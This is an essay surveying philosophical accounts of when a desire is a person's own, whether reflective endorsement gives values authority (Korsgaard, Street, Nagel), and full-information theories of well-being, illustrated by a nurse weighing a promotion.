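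The decision should produce wholeheartedness, which means that the person is not divided about where she stands. She can still be tempted. The unwilling addict could be wholehearted in his opposition to the drug although he craves it every day, and the nurse could be wholehearted about staying on the ward while the salary still tempts her. She would lack wholeheartedness if she wanted her ambition to prevail and also wanted to be rid of it.

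In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt used what he called satisfaction to explain how the series of higher-order desires ends. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no tendency to change her condition. Satisfaction is not a further attitude, so the question of whether she endorses it does not arise. By 2005 he described identification as largely the default. People accept most of what they find in themselves without noticing, and a desire becomes alien only when they reject it. He allows that this acceptance may come "in weary resignation".

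A resigned nurse might therefore own her ambition without approving of it. She has tried to stop minding who gets promoted, has failed, and has accepted that she is like this. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt says outright in a later reply to Watson that a person can identify with a desire without endorsing it. This makes his account more realistic, but he no longer explains ownership by endorsement. However, a nurse might have no inclination to change because she is depressed or worn out after eleven years of night shifts, and it would be odd if exhaustion could make a desire her own.

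Wholeheartedness may not even be desirable. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue from cases in which being torn contributes to a person's wellbeing. The nurse may be one such case. If she stayed on the ward by persuading herself that the post had nothing to offer, she would be more at peace but mistaken about the post.

### Policies

Michael Bratman looks for a person's standpoint in how she organizes her life over time. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he picks out three features of adult human agents. They reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies in advance, and they see themselves as lasting through projects they begin, develop and complete. He explains identification by policies about what to count as a reason when deliberating. The nurse might have a policy of giving great weight to time with patients whenever she chooses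 shifts or training, and a policy of giving no weight to the pleasure of outranking her colleague.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman wants to show that such a simple way of forming intentions can help with a wide range of problems about agency. Policies help with the regress because they connect what a person does at different times. The nurse's policy connects the course she turned down five years ago with the shifts she will ask for next spring. Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke think that psychological connections of this sort make someone the same person over time. If they are right, there is a reason to count the policy as her own that doesn't apply to a passing second-order desire and doesn't depend on a third-order desire.

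A policy can also settle a choice that judgement leaves open. The nurse may think that ward nursing and management are both good lives and that neither is better. Watson's account then gives her no basis for choosing, but a policy of putting patients first can make one of the lives her own without her having to think it better. However, a person can keep a policy after losing the convictions behind it. The nurse may go on refusing courses out of habit, years after she stopped seeing the point. Bratman also requires that she be satisfied with the policy, meaning that it does not conflict with her other policies of the same kind. This rules out a policy she is fighting, but does not rule out one she no longer thinks about.

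### Where the desire came from

Suppose a hospital short of managers hires a hypnotist to give one of its nurses the ambition to become a manager. If the hypnotist implanted only that desire, she would wake up puzzled by it. But suppose the hypnotist also implants a wish to be moved by the ambition, a judgement that management is the best life for her and a policy of putting promotion first, and leaves her untroubled by any of them. She would then meet Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's conditions for a desire to be her own, yet most people would still say that the ambition was the hospital's idea and not hers.

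Watson illustrates this problem with the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love the lives it assigns them. These citizens might well have effective second-order volitions. Watson admits that the objection applies equally to his own account.

Frankfurt is untroubled by it. In 1971 he considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately made an addict, and said that the addict and the other person might both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who, unknown to each other, flick two switches for the same light at the same moment. In 2005 he wrote that what counts is people's present effort to define and manage themselves, not how they came to be as they are. He points out that nobody designs her life from scratch. The nurse did not choose her parents or her temperament, and if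 outside causes disqualified a desire, she would have no desires of her own. This is a good argument against disqualifying every desire with outside causes, but it leaves open whether hypnosis is worse than an ordinary childhood.

In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have disabled her capacity for it. The hypnotized nurse would presumably be outraged to learn about that night, so her ambition would fail the test. If the hypnotist had also made sure that she would not mind, the ambition would still fail, because he would have interfered with her capacity to reflect.

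The test is most useful for adaptive preferences, which people form by shrinking their wants to fit poor options. Jon Elster named his book about them, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose the nurse had a small child and applied twice for promotion. The hospital did not let managers work part-time, and it turned her down both times. Her interest faded, and a year later she was telling friends she had never wanted to be a manager. Her wish to stay with patients, which has seemed the deeper of her two desires, may be partly an adaptation to being turned down.

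Christman would have her look back at that year. She might say that the refusals hurt but gave her time to find out how much she loved the work, and that she is glad of it. Or she might realize that she had talked herself out of something she wanted, and feel cheated. Her wish to stay would be her own in the first case and not in the second. This test seems fairer than dismissing every preference that has adjusted to circumstances, since someone who can no longer dance after an injury may sensibly come to love choreography.

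However, someone who has adapted thoroughly may also approve of how she came to adapt. If the nurse grew up believing that mothers should not run departments, she may look back on the refusals and find them proper. Christman can answer that her upbringing disabled her capacity to reflect, but then he has to explain how such an upbringing differs from an education. The 1991 test also seems to exclude too many desires. The nurse may have learned patience from a ward sister who humiliated her in front of patients. She would have resisted that training if she could, and would not wish it on anyone, yet her patience is surely her own. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks instead whether a person would feel alienated from the desire itself in light of its history. Under this test, the nurse's patience can be her own even if she condemns the way she was taught it.

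### Huckleberry Finn

Except where Frankfurt settles for resignation, these philosophers all rely on what a person thinks of her desires or of the actions they favour. But Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn thinks badly of the best thing he does. Huck, a white boy from slave-holding Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck's conscience torments him because he has learned that helping a slave run away is robbing the owner, who never did Huck any harm. He resolves to hand Jim over and paddles off to do it. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck finds that he cannot give Jim up. He says the man is white, and afterwards he is ashamed of his weakness.

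Jonathan Bennett, in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), treats Huck's choice about whether to turn Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck can think of arguments only for turning Jim in, and he never concludes that slavery is wrong. Bennett concludes that people should sometimes let their sympathies correct their principles, since the principles may be dreadful.

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit. She thinks that as he talks with Jim on their journey and shares his hopes and fears, Huck comes to see that Jim is a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. He therefore acts for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one, and deserves praise for an act he believes is wrong. If he had acted on a mere feeling, it would have been lucky that the feeling led him to do the right thing.

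Huck's case is awkward for accounts based on endorsement. He seems to want to be moved by his desire to obey his conscience, but something else moves him, so on Frankfurt's 1971 account he resembles the unwilling addict. On Watson's account, his sympathy obstructs his judgement.

The nurse could make a smaller version of Huck's mistake. She learned in training to keep a professional distance and finish her notes on time. She sits with a frightened man for twenty minutes, does the notes after her shift, and scolds herself for being soft. If an interviewer asked her to reflect carefully on her values, she might name efficiency and leave out the softness, or mention it as a fault.

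Defenders of endorsement can reply that a motive can be good without being the person's own, and that Huck acted well but did not govern himself. This reply has some merit. Huck is ashamed of acting on his kindness, and he cannot rely on it because he may follow his conscience next time. But it would be strange to praise Huck for his sympathy if it were no more his than a spasm. Defenders should probably accept that a motive can be a person's own either by belonging to her considered standpoint or by showing what she is like, and claim only that endorsement explains the first kind of ownership.

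Watson could suggest that Huck's conscience is the part of him that is alien. He says that attitudes acquired by upbringing are often expressed in the language of value and accompanied by guilt, as Huck's are. But in Watson's examples the person's own judgement no longer agrees with their upbringing, while Huck's still does. Frankfurt could say that Huck cares about Jim, cannot stop caring at will, and is mistaken about his own will. This makes the sympathy Huck's own, but it sets aside what Huck thinks of it.

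The most natural defence is that Huck has reflected badly. He has heard only one opinion about slavery all his life. If he had heard others, and had practice in questioning what adults told him, he would probably come to approve of what he did for Jim. Hypothetical endorsement would then give the right verdict, unlike his actual endorsement. But defenders of this view have to describe good reflection without defining it as whatever would lead Huck to side with Jim.

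### The wish to stay on the ward

These philosophers could all disagree about whether the nurse's wish to stay on the ward is her own. Suppose she wants this wish to decide her answer to the hospital, though her reservations return every few days. In a calm moment, she judges that management would be the more worthwhile job. For years, her settled policy has been to refuse work that would take her away from patients. If she looked back at the year when the hospital turned her down, she would feel cheated by how her interest in promotion faded. She stays at a bedside because somebody there is afraid. An interviewer who learned all this would still have to decide which of these facts mattered.

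| Account | What decides the matter | Her wish to stay on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | Whether she wants the wish to move her | Hers, because she wants it to decide her answer |
| Watson, 1975 | Whether it reflects her judgement of what is most worth doing | Not what she most values, because she ranks management higher |
| Frankfurt, 1987 | Whether she is wholehearted | Not yet fully hers, because of her reservations |
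| Bratman | Whether her policies for deliberation support it | Hers, provided that no other policy of hers conflicts |
| Christman | Whether she would accept how it developed | Not hers, because she would feel cheated |
| Arpaly, on praise and not ownership | Whether it responds to a good reason | To her credit, whatever she thinks of it |

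## Whether surviving reflection gives a value authority

If the nurse's wish to stay on the ward passed all these tests, it would be as much her own as any wish could be. But she could still ask why she should act on it.

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, raises this question about morality in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), lectures she expanded into a book in 1996. Her "normative question" is what justifies the claims that moral standards make on people. Explaining how people came to have these standards doesn't answer it, although some explanations make it urgent. For example, the satirist Bernard Mandeville suggested that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard's main objection is that nobody who believed this would stay committed to virtue, since it is hard to see why anyone should give up what she most wants to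 suit a politician.

The nurse might have a similar shock if she found an old memo in which the hospital's managers agreed to praise dedication to patients because dedicated nurses stay late without asking for pay. She might then see her devotion as a trick somebody had played on her. Or she might be furious with the managers and go on sitting with frightened patients exactly as before.

### Approving of one's own nature

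Korsgaard calls one way of answering the normative question the reflective endorsement method. It suits philosophers who think that morality comes from human nature rather than from moral facts that hold regardless of what people feel. They explain why people have moral feelings, then ask whether people who accepted the explanation would still approve of having them. If so, people have good reason to let the feelings guide them. In the chapter *Reflective endorsement*, Korsgaard (1996) traces the method to a fear that the true explanation of people's moral beliefs might not sustain those beliefs.

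Korsgaard's main historical example is David Hume, who wrote that someone who looks for the vice in a wilful murder will not find it until he looks within himself and finds a feeling of disapproval. If the disapproval is what makes the murder vicious, it makes no sense to ask whether the disapproval is true. But people can ask whether it is good for them to be disposed to feel it. Hume thought it was, because virtuous people are useful and agreeable to themselves and others, they enjoy being liked, and wishing someone else well can be at least as satisfying as a selfish wish.

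Korsgaard finds a more specific test in Hume's earlier work, which is whether a mental faculty approves of itself. The understanding fails because the longer people reason about whether their reasoning leads to the truth, the less they trust it. The moral sense passes, since people who trace it back to sympathy approve of sympathy as well. But a malicious man might examine his malice and delight in it, so self-approval alone cannot distinguish a good disposition from a bad one. Hume also needs to show that virtue, unlike malice, is good for the person who has it. Korsgaard thinks he got the idea from Francis Hutcheson, who held that people can judge the moral sense by its own standards, by benevolence or by self-interest, but cannot ask whether something is good from outside all these points of view.

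Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), applied a similar test to whole ways of life. On his view, a society's values are more like a place where people live than like theories that could be true or false, and the question is whether human beings flourish there. Korsgaard illustrates this with ideals of masculinity and femininity. People who reject these ideals usually say that they stunted everybody's growth, rather than that they are false, and stop using the words.

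Korsgaard thinks the method leads further than Hume or Williams took it. She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has left his money to medical research. After his death, the lawyer finds a later, valid will that nobody else knows about. It leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer would hate herself for suppressing the will. But having read Hume, she believes she disapproves of injustice because unjust acts tend to undermine a system that everyone needs. Suppressing this will would not undermine that system, so her disapproval seems to her to have no basis here, and she would get rid of it if she could.

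So approving of a disposition in general does not settle whether to act on it today. The lawyer has to examine the particular motive. If she then decides to do whatever is most useful, she can also ask why usefulness should move her. Korsgaard concludes that reflective endorsement is both a way for philosophers to justify morality and something people do whenever they decide whether to act on a desire. She thinks morality consists in doing it properly.

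### From having a desire to valuing humanity

Korsgaard's own argument starts from this ordinary kind of deliberation. The book was published with comments by G. A. Cohen, Williams, Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, and others. Sharon Street later criticised the argument. In outline, Korsgaard argues as follows.

1. People can notice their own desires. Someone who notices a desire gains some distance from it and can ask whether to act on it.
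2. While she is asking, the strength of the desire cannot answer for her. She needs a reason, and the desire gives her one only if she endorses it. Nagel asks why she has to decide at all.
3. To endorse some desires and reject others, she needs a principle that expresses how she thinks of herself. Her reasons therefore come from her practical identities. Nagel denies this, because he thinks she could be recognizing reasons that were there already.
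4. She needs practical identities because she is human, and human beings cannot act without them. If she values any of them, she is committed to valuing her humanity. Cohen and Street deny this.
5. Reasons are things that people can share, so she must also value humanity in other people. Williams denies that her own commitments can oblige her in this way.

A practical identity is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. "Nurse", "mother" and "Catholic" could all be practical identities, and most people have a jumble of them. Korsgaard points out that ordinary speech connects these identities with obligation. People say that a psychiatrist doesn't violate her patients' confidence, without needing to add that she ought not to. If an act would end a nurse's life as the person she values being, and she would rather die than do it, then on this account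 her obligation not to do it is unconditional.

The account also implies that no human being can be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. Someone who always does what she feels like doing treats the desire of the moment as a reason, so she has a principle, although a poor one.

Up to this point, the identity could be almost anything. An egoist thinks of herself as the steward of her own interests, and her reasons follow from that. Korsgaard admits that this leaves an element of relativism, which the argument to humanity in the fourth step is meant to limit. She develops that argument by considering communitarians, who hold that people need ties to particular communities. If a communitarian defends these ties because human beings need them, his reason does not come from any one of his communities. He is speaking as a human being, and he must think it matters that human beings get what they need.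 The nurse might likewise ask why it matters that she live up to being a nurse. If she answers that people need some such identity to live by, her reason would apply equally to a teacher or a carpenter.

A condition of valuing things need not itself be valuable, however. The nurse could not value anything without oxygen, but it doesn't follow that she must value oxygen for its own sake. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, reports this objection and Korsgaard's recent response. Korsgaard now thinks she doesn't need a general principle about conditions of value. She claims only that when people treat what is good for them as worth pursuing, they express a value they place on themselves. This more modest claim fits the nurse when she wants a rest or a pay rise, but less well when she stays late with a frightened man. Her staying shows that she thinks he matters,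 but it is poor evidence that she thinks she matters too.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not settle whether the nurse should take the post, since both jobs are ways of helping people. Korsgaard says that particular identities still give people reasons after they have accepted the value of humanity, and that she has no account of how to settle conflicts. The argument would rule out taking the post in order to bully a colleague, but the nurse would still have to weigh her practical identities as she did before.

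### Making a reason or finding one

The first of Nagel's three questions is why the reflective self must decide anything, when it could just watch what the unreflective self believes and does. The nurse would find this hard to keep up, because the hospital wants her answer by Friday, and if she only watches herself dither until then, she will have turned the post down. His second question is why she must decide on the basis of reasons, which are general and would apply again in similar cases. The main disagreement is over his third question, how she determines what those reasons are.

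Nagel is a realist about reasons. He thinks a consideration can count in favour of an act whether or not anybody endorses it. Suppose a man would rather die than betray several people to their killers, and says he could not live with himself otherwise. Nagel thinks it would be unappreciative to explain his choice by his conception of himself. The reason he could not live with himself must be what the betrayal would do to the others. Similarly, the nurse sits with a frightened man because he is frightened. She may well lose her self-respect if she leaves him, but only because she already thinks his fear is a reason to stay.

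Korsgaard replies in her lectures that realists have never discovered any of the reasons they believe in. They feel confident that certain claims have authority over them, and they posit independent reasons to support that confidence. If confidence can support the theory, it could support the moral claims directly. Korsgaard agrees with Nagel that when the nurse has an impulse, the nurse looks to see whether it is really a reason and can get the answer wrong. But she takes this looking to mean asking whether the nurse could make acting on the impulse a law for herself, which is a test of endorsement.

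Plato's example of a borrowed weapon shows what this test is supposed to detect. A man might refuse to return it because he wants it for himself, or because the owner has gone mad and may hurt someone. He does the same thing in both cases, but only the second policy is good. If the weapon were his own, keeping it because he wants it for himself would be acceptable, even though the purpose is the same as in the bad policy. Korsgaard concludes that a policy is good because of the way its act and purpose fit together.

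Korsgaard's complaint about confidence is fair if realists claim to have proved that independent reasons exist, but it does not show that endorsement creates reasons. When the nurse decides whether to endorse her wish to stay, she thinks about the man's fear, how long he has been alone and who else could sit with him. If these considerations guide her endorsement, they seem to have had some weight before she gave it. If nothing guides it, her endorsement is arbitrary. In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea makes the related objection that Korsgaard cannot adequately justify the resources people use to criticise their own practical identities, and that the laws people give themselves therefore risk being arbitrary.

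### The Mafioso

Cohen thought Korsgaard's account would give authority to the wrong things. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, and who sees no point in keeping a promise or relieving suffering for its own sake. When the code requires something hideous and the Mafioso is tempted to run away, he steels himself and does it. He has stood back from his desires, consulted his idea of who he is and obeyed the law it gives him. If this is how people come to have obligations, he seems to have an obligation to do the hideous thing.

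The lectures contain a forerunner of the Mafioso, a knight who says he will be dishonoured unless he duels a man who has insulted him. Korsgaard notes that he may be quite right that he would lose his standing, and that his standing is his identity. But she does not conclude that it is all right to try to kill someone for an insult.

In her reply to Cohen, which the book prints with his comment, she says that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, and not only that he feels it. As Bagnoli quotes her, the endorsement "does the normative work", rather than the arguments that led to it. But she thinks he has a deeper obligation to give up being a Mafioso, because reflection has its own rule, which is to continue until no further question remains. If he asked why strength and honour matter, he would find that they matter to him because he values his own humanity, and then that he must value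 everyone's.

Many people will find the first half of this reply hard to accept. They would rather say that the Mafioso feels bound to kill a witness but is not. According to Bagnoli, endorsement can explain why a person finds a demand authoritative when he deliberates without explaining why the demand has a legitimate claim on him.

The second half depends entirely on the argument to humanity. *Deep Reflection*, a defence of Korsgaard, holds that her critics have overlooked how much immoral action comes from inadequate reflection. That is plausible for most real criminals, who probably avoid thinking about their victims. But Cohen's Mafioso might think about his victims at length. If he says that honour simply matters, Korsgaard will tell him that he has stopped too soon, and he can ask why she is allowed to stop at humanity. She answers that nobody can act without valuing humanity. Unless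 that argument works, she has no independent way to show that he has reflected less than she has.

Cohen also attacked the link between obligation and identity. Korsgaard had written that an obligation is always a reaction against a threatened loss of identity. According to Downing, Cohen replied that a person can do something he thinks wrong and recognize it as typical of him. The nurse may snap at the same anxious relative every Sunday, know that she shouldn't, and think that it is just like her, without losing her identity as a nurse. Korsgaard does allow that an identity can survive occasional lapses, and that people make exceptions for themselves because they know this. But if one lapse does so little damage, the threat to the nurse's identity seems too slight to explain why snapping at the relative was wrong.

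### What is owed to someone else

Bagnoli counts Williams and Cohen among the critics who object that Korsgaard puts the source of moral obligation in the wrong place. Snapping at the relative was wrong mainly because of what it did to the relative. Similarly, if the nurse falsified a patient's chart, she might lose respect for herself, but her main reason not to do it is that the patient could die.

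Williams had already questioned arguments that move from what a person must value in herself to what she must value in others. In 1985 he argued against Alan Gewirth, who had tried to derive morality from the requirements of simply being an agent. Consistency may force the nurse to admit that a stranger's aims give the stranger reasons, just as her own aims give her reasons, but it doesn't follow that the stranger's aims give the nurse reasons. Williams also observed that the person who stands back from her desires is still the person who has them, so reflection doesn't turn her into an impartial judge who must take everyone's desires equally seriously.

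Korsgaard grants that consistency is not enough. Even if an argument from consistency worked, she adds, it would show only that the nurse owed it to herself to treat other people well. To explain what the nurse owes to them, Korsgaard argues that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to communicate to anyone else. If someone calls the nurse's name in a corridor, she can walk on, but she will be ignoring him and will probably feel that she owes him an excuse. If a stranger torments a man and the man asks how he would like it, the stranger has to think about the question. He realizes that he would resent such treatment and would think his tormentor obliged to stop. He has then admitted that a person can place others under an obligation just by being a person, and this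 applies to the man he is tormenting.

This describes ordinary life well. People do respond to each other's requests without first looking for a private reason to, and it takes some effort not to respond. But a person can fully understand a plea and still refuse to grant it any authority. Some cruelty depends on that understanding, as when a torturer enjoys knowing that his victim is begging him to stop. Brown (2013) says there is widespread concern that Korsgaard has not shown why anyone must respect humanity in others, and thinks that her account of reflection can be saved only with substantial changes.

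Bagnoli offers a way to keep part of Korsgaard's view. Falsifying the chart is wrong primarily because of what it does to the patient. The nurse's inability to tolerate herself afterwards helps to explain how the obligation comes to bind her, but it does not make the falsification wrong. We could easily describe Nagel's man who refuses to betray others in the same terms. Bagnoli's view seems right, and it means that explaining how a value comes to bind a person from within does not explain why it should.

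### Street and the coherent Caligula

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons do not exist independently of what people value, but she thinks the argument to humanity fails. She defends a form of constructivism on which a person's reasons depend on that person's evaluative standpoint, which consists of everything the person values and their judgements about what counts in favour of what. For Street, a person has a reason to do something if this follows from their standpoint, given the facts.

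On this account the nurse can still be mistaken about her reasons. If managers have no say in night staffing, her wish to improve it gives her no reason to take the post, whatever she believes. Valuing something also limits what she can believe about her reasons. If she thinks she must improve night staffing and knows that only the post would let her do it, she has to see some reason to take it. If she saw none, she wouldn't really think she must improve night staffing.

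Street denies that any particular values follow from the bare fact of valuing something. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), she argues that someone who sets aside all her values at once and asks whether she should value anything has also set aside everything that could settle the question. Hutcheson made nearly the same point about the moral sense, and Korsgaard reports it with approval. Korsgaard would answer that the nurse has to value something, because otherwise she could not act. But this doesn't give the nurse a reason to value anything, just as being unable to avoid falling once she steps off a roof doesn't give her a reason to approve of falling.

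So Street faces a harder version of the Mafioso case, which philosophers have named after the Roman emperor Caligula. This Caligula values torturing people for fun above everything else. He has made no factual mistake, his attitudes all fit together, and no amount of reflection would change his mind. On Street's account, he has reason to torture people. Likewise, a perfectly coherent person who cared nothing about a drowning child would have no reason to pull the child out, even if he could do so without any sacrifice.

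Street accepts these consequences and tries to make them less shocking. *Objectivity and truth* (2010), a blog post about her work, sets out some of her replies. Hardly any human being could meet the conditions, because a person's beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony. A real tyrant usually also wants affection, loyalty or a good night's sleep, and may have reasons to stop that he has never noticed. Street also thinks that if people imagined the coherent Caligula in full and vivid detail, his reasons would seem less counterintuitive. He would be so unlike any human being that ordinary reactions to human cruelty would be a poor guide to him. His having a reason to torture also doesn't take away anyone else's reason to stop him, and everyone who cares about his victims has every reason to lock him up.

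These replies make Caligula less threatening in practice, but they don't answer someone who says that Caligula ought not to torture anyone and is wrong to think otherwise. Street gives up that judgement mainly because she thinks realism is worse. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who cared for their children, for instance, left more descendants. If there were truths about value independent of anyone's attitudes, evolution would have led people to them only by an extraordinary coincidence.

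Street compares the realist's position to a lottery. There are countless coherent systems of values, including Caligula's and that of a man who only wants to count blades of grass. If just one of them were independently true, people should expect it not to be their own. *Moral lottery* (2011), a blog post, objects that people give every lottery ticket an equal chance because they know how the draw works. They know nothing comparable about systems of values, so they need not give Caligula's system the same chance of being true as one that condemns torture. Street can reply that they are using their own values to set the odds. They are, but if Hutcheson was right that nobody can judge values from outside all of them, it is unfair to expect them to do anything else.

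### Holding a value and being right about it

A value that survives reflection may still lack authority. The philosophers in this dispute could agree that a person holds a value stably but disagree about whether it is a good one to live by.

Suppose a sister on the nurse's ward humiliates junior staff because she believes fear makes careful nurses. She knows she got this belief from the sister who trained her. She has thought about those years, remembers crying in the linen cupboard, and still approves. An interviewer who learned all this could accurately report that she endorses her severity on reflection.

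Korsgaard, Street and Nagel could all accept the interviewer's report. Korsgaard would say that the sister hasn't finished reflecting, because she hasn't seen what valuing her own humanity commits her to. For Street, whether the sister has reason to stop frightening juniors depends on what else she values. If she cares most about patients' safety, and frightened juniors hide their mistakes, she has a strong reason to stop that she has failed to notice. She has no such reason if she cares about fear for its own sake and nothing else she values counts against it. Nagel could say that the juniors' misery counts against what she does, whatever she thinks of it.

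Failing to survive reflection also does not make a value bad. Huckleberry Finn judged his sympathy for Jim by the principles he had and was ashamed of it. Korsgaard's lawyer thought carefully about her reluctance to destroy the will and could not justify it. Williams held that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge by making people lose confidence in concepts they had used well. If the nurse stopped sitting with frightened patients after reading the managers' memo, she would learn that her devotion could not survive knowing where it came from. But the patients would be just as frightened, and she might have been right to sit with them.

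## What a fully informed person would want

The nurse could also ask a simpler question, which is whether the management post would be good for her. Her present wishes are a poor guide, because she might want the post badly in March and be miserable in it by Christmas. Philosophers who hold a full-information account consult a better-placed version of her instead. In its general form, the account says:

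Let S+ be a version of a person, S, who has full information and makes no errors of reasoning. Something is good for S if and only if S+ would want S to pursue it in S's actual situation.

The idea owes much to John Stuart Mill, who compared two options by asking which one people would prefer if they were acquainted with both. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt among the many philosophers who developed or endorsed it. In his examples, a woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would fail, and someone who has never tried pineapple may not want to taste it, although she would love it.

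S+ may also want S to do things that are not good for S. With full information, the nurse might want herself to stay on the ward for her patients' sake, even though she would be less happy there. Most versions of the account therefore count only some of S+'s wants, and Sobel reports that philosophers have found it difficult to say which. This difficulty matters less to someone collecting people's values, since a person's values can be entirely about other people.

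### Why S+ gives advice

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, explains the account with a traveller called Lonnie, who is miserable in a foreign country. He is homesick, has an upset stomach, and craves a glass of milk. He is also dehydrated but can't tell, and milk is hard to digest, so drinking it would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear liquids would soon help Lonnie's body and even ease his homesickness, and he knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Taking both into account, he would want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he wants milk.

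Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie rather than for himself, because acquiring full information changes what a person needs. Lonnie could use more information, but Lonnie-Plus already has all of it. Similarly, the nurse might benefit from shadowing a manager for two weeks. S+ would find this a waste of her own time, because she already knows what the job is like, but she could still recommend it to the nurse.

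Following the example of a better self can also be dangerous. Michael Smith, a philosopher who defends a related account of reasons for action, adapts a case of Watson's about a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. If the player were fully rational, he would feel no such anger and would walk over to shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, he would hit the man, so his fully rational self would advise him to leave the court. In a review of Smith's work, Overton distinguishes between seeking advice for someone in one's current psychological state and looking to the example of a better self who is not in that state.

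Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, thinks the example model can handle Smith's cases. He adds that a model based on advice no longer connects a person's reasons to her own motivation, because being moved to do something is different from advising somebody else to do it. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that such advice depends too much on the actual person's psychology to remove that connection. Her reply fits Lonnie well. Lonnie-Plus recommends water because Lonnie wants to feel better, and he considers Lonnie's tastes.

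There may still be limits on what an advisor can sensibly want. Suppose S+ knows that the nurse would come to love drawing up budgets, but nothing S+ could tell her would convince her of it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that S+ cannot want her to want something it would be irrational for her to want. He concludes that S+'s recommendations are limited by the information S+ could reliably convey to her. Railton can partly avoid this limit, since he says that Lonnie-Plus might only want Lonnie to act in a way that would satisfy a desire for clear liquids. The nurse could likewise take the post for its salary and discover later that she loves drawing up budgets. The general form avoids much of Shemmer's difficulty because it concerns what S+ would want S to pursue.

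Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his dehydration, his tastes and what the liquids would do to him, not because Lonnie-Plus would want them. He compares this to a physicist's estimate of how likely a sample of uranium is to decay at a certain rate. If the true probability is one in five, an ideally informed physicist will estimate one in five, but her estimate does not determine the probability. Railton also thinks facts about a person's interests can explain events. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear liquids. He drinks them and perks up while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants better match his own interests, whether or not he knows why.

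Sobel describes a more subjective version, in which a thing is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. Both versions could imply that the same drink is good for Lonnie, but for different reasons.

### What different theories add to the person

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a thing is good if it is rational to desire, meaning that a person would desire it after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind every piece of information that could affect her desires, drawn from logic, the science of her day and publicly available evidence. Brandt called the process "value-free reflection" because nobody tells her what she ought to want.

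Suppose the nurse dreads budgets because a teacher once mocked her arithmetic. She repeatedly reminds herself that she calculates drug doses correctly on every shift and that the hospital has finance officers to help. In Brandt's sense, the dread is irrational if it fades and rational if it survives, even if her colleagues find it odd. His test depends only on what she herself desires after the therapy, so there is no separate advisor. He does not expect everyone to end up with the same desires, because people's temperaments and histories differ.

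Railton idealizes the person further, giving her unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knowledge of all the facts about herself and her circumstances, including the laws that govern them. He then asks what she would want to want if she were in the actual person's position. He expects people's interests to be alike only to the extent that the people and their situations are alike. He even allows that some people might be "put together" so that they need unappetizing things to flourish. He thinks we can object that cruelty is immoral without insisting that it could never be good for anyone who practises it. On this point, his view of the coherent Caligula would be closer to Street's than to Korsgaard's.

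David Lewis was interested in values generally, not only in what is good for one person. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), he proposes that something is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He explains valuing as desiring to desire, which is a second-order desire. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Besides knowing that managers spend half their week in meetings, the nurse would have to imagine such a week in detail, including the satisfaction of getting a rota approved, and then see whether she wanted to want that life.

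If people would value different things even with full imaginative acquaintance, Lewis's "we" may cover only the speaker and people with similar dispositions. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if people had been disposed differently, but admits that it "comes too close for comfort".

Smith expects much more agreement. His paper appeared beside Lewis's in a symposium published as Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). It holds that an act is right if a person would desire to do it after deliberating by principles valid for every rational creature. One candidate principle is that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is to that extent desirable. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith described a fully rational person as someone who has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and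 who has made her desires as coherent and unified as she could. What a person's fully rational self would want her to do determines her reasons. Smith thought that all fully rational people would have to agree in these desires for anyone to have moral reasons at all.

Smith expected this because he wanted to make sense of disapproval. Someone who grew up in Leningrad will probably love Leningrad, and someone from Berlin will probably love Berlin. It would be absurd for either to disapprove of the other, since neither has made a mistake. Smith thinks people would be alarmed to discover that caring about justice was like this. If the nurse disapproves of a ward sister who humiliates junior staff, she thinks the sister has got something wrong, not just that they trained in different places.

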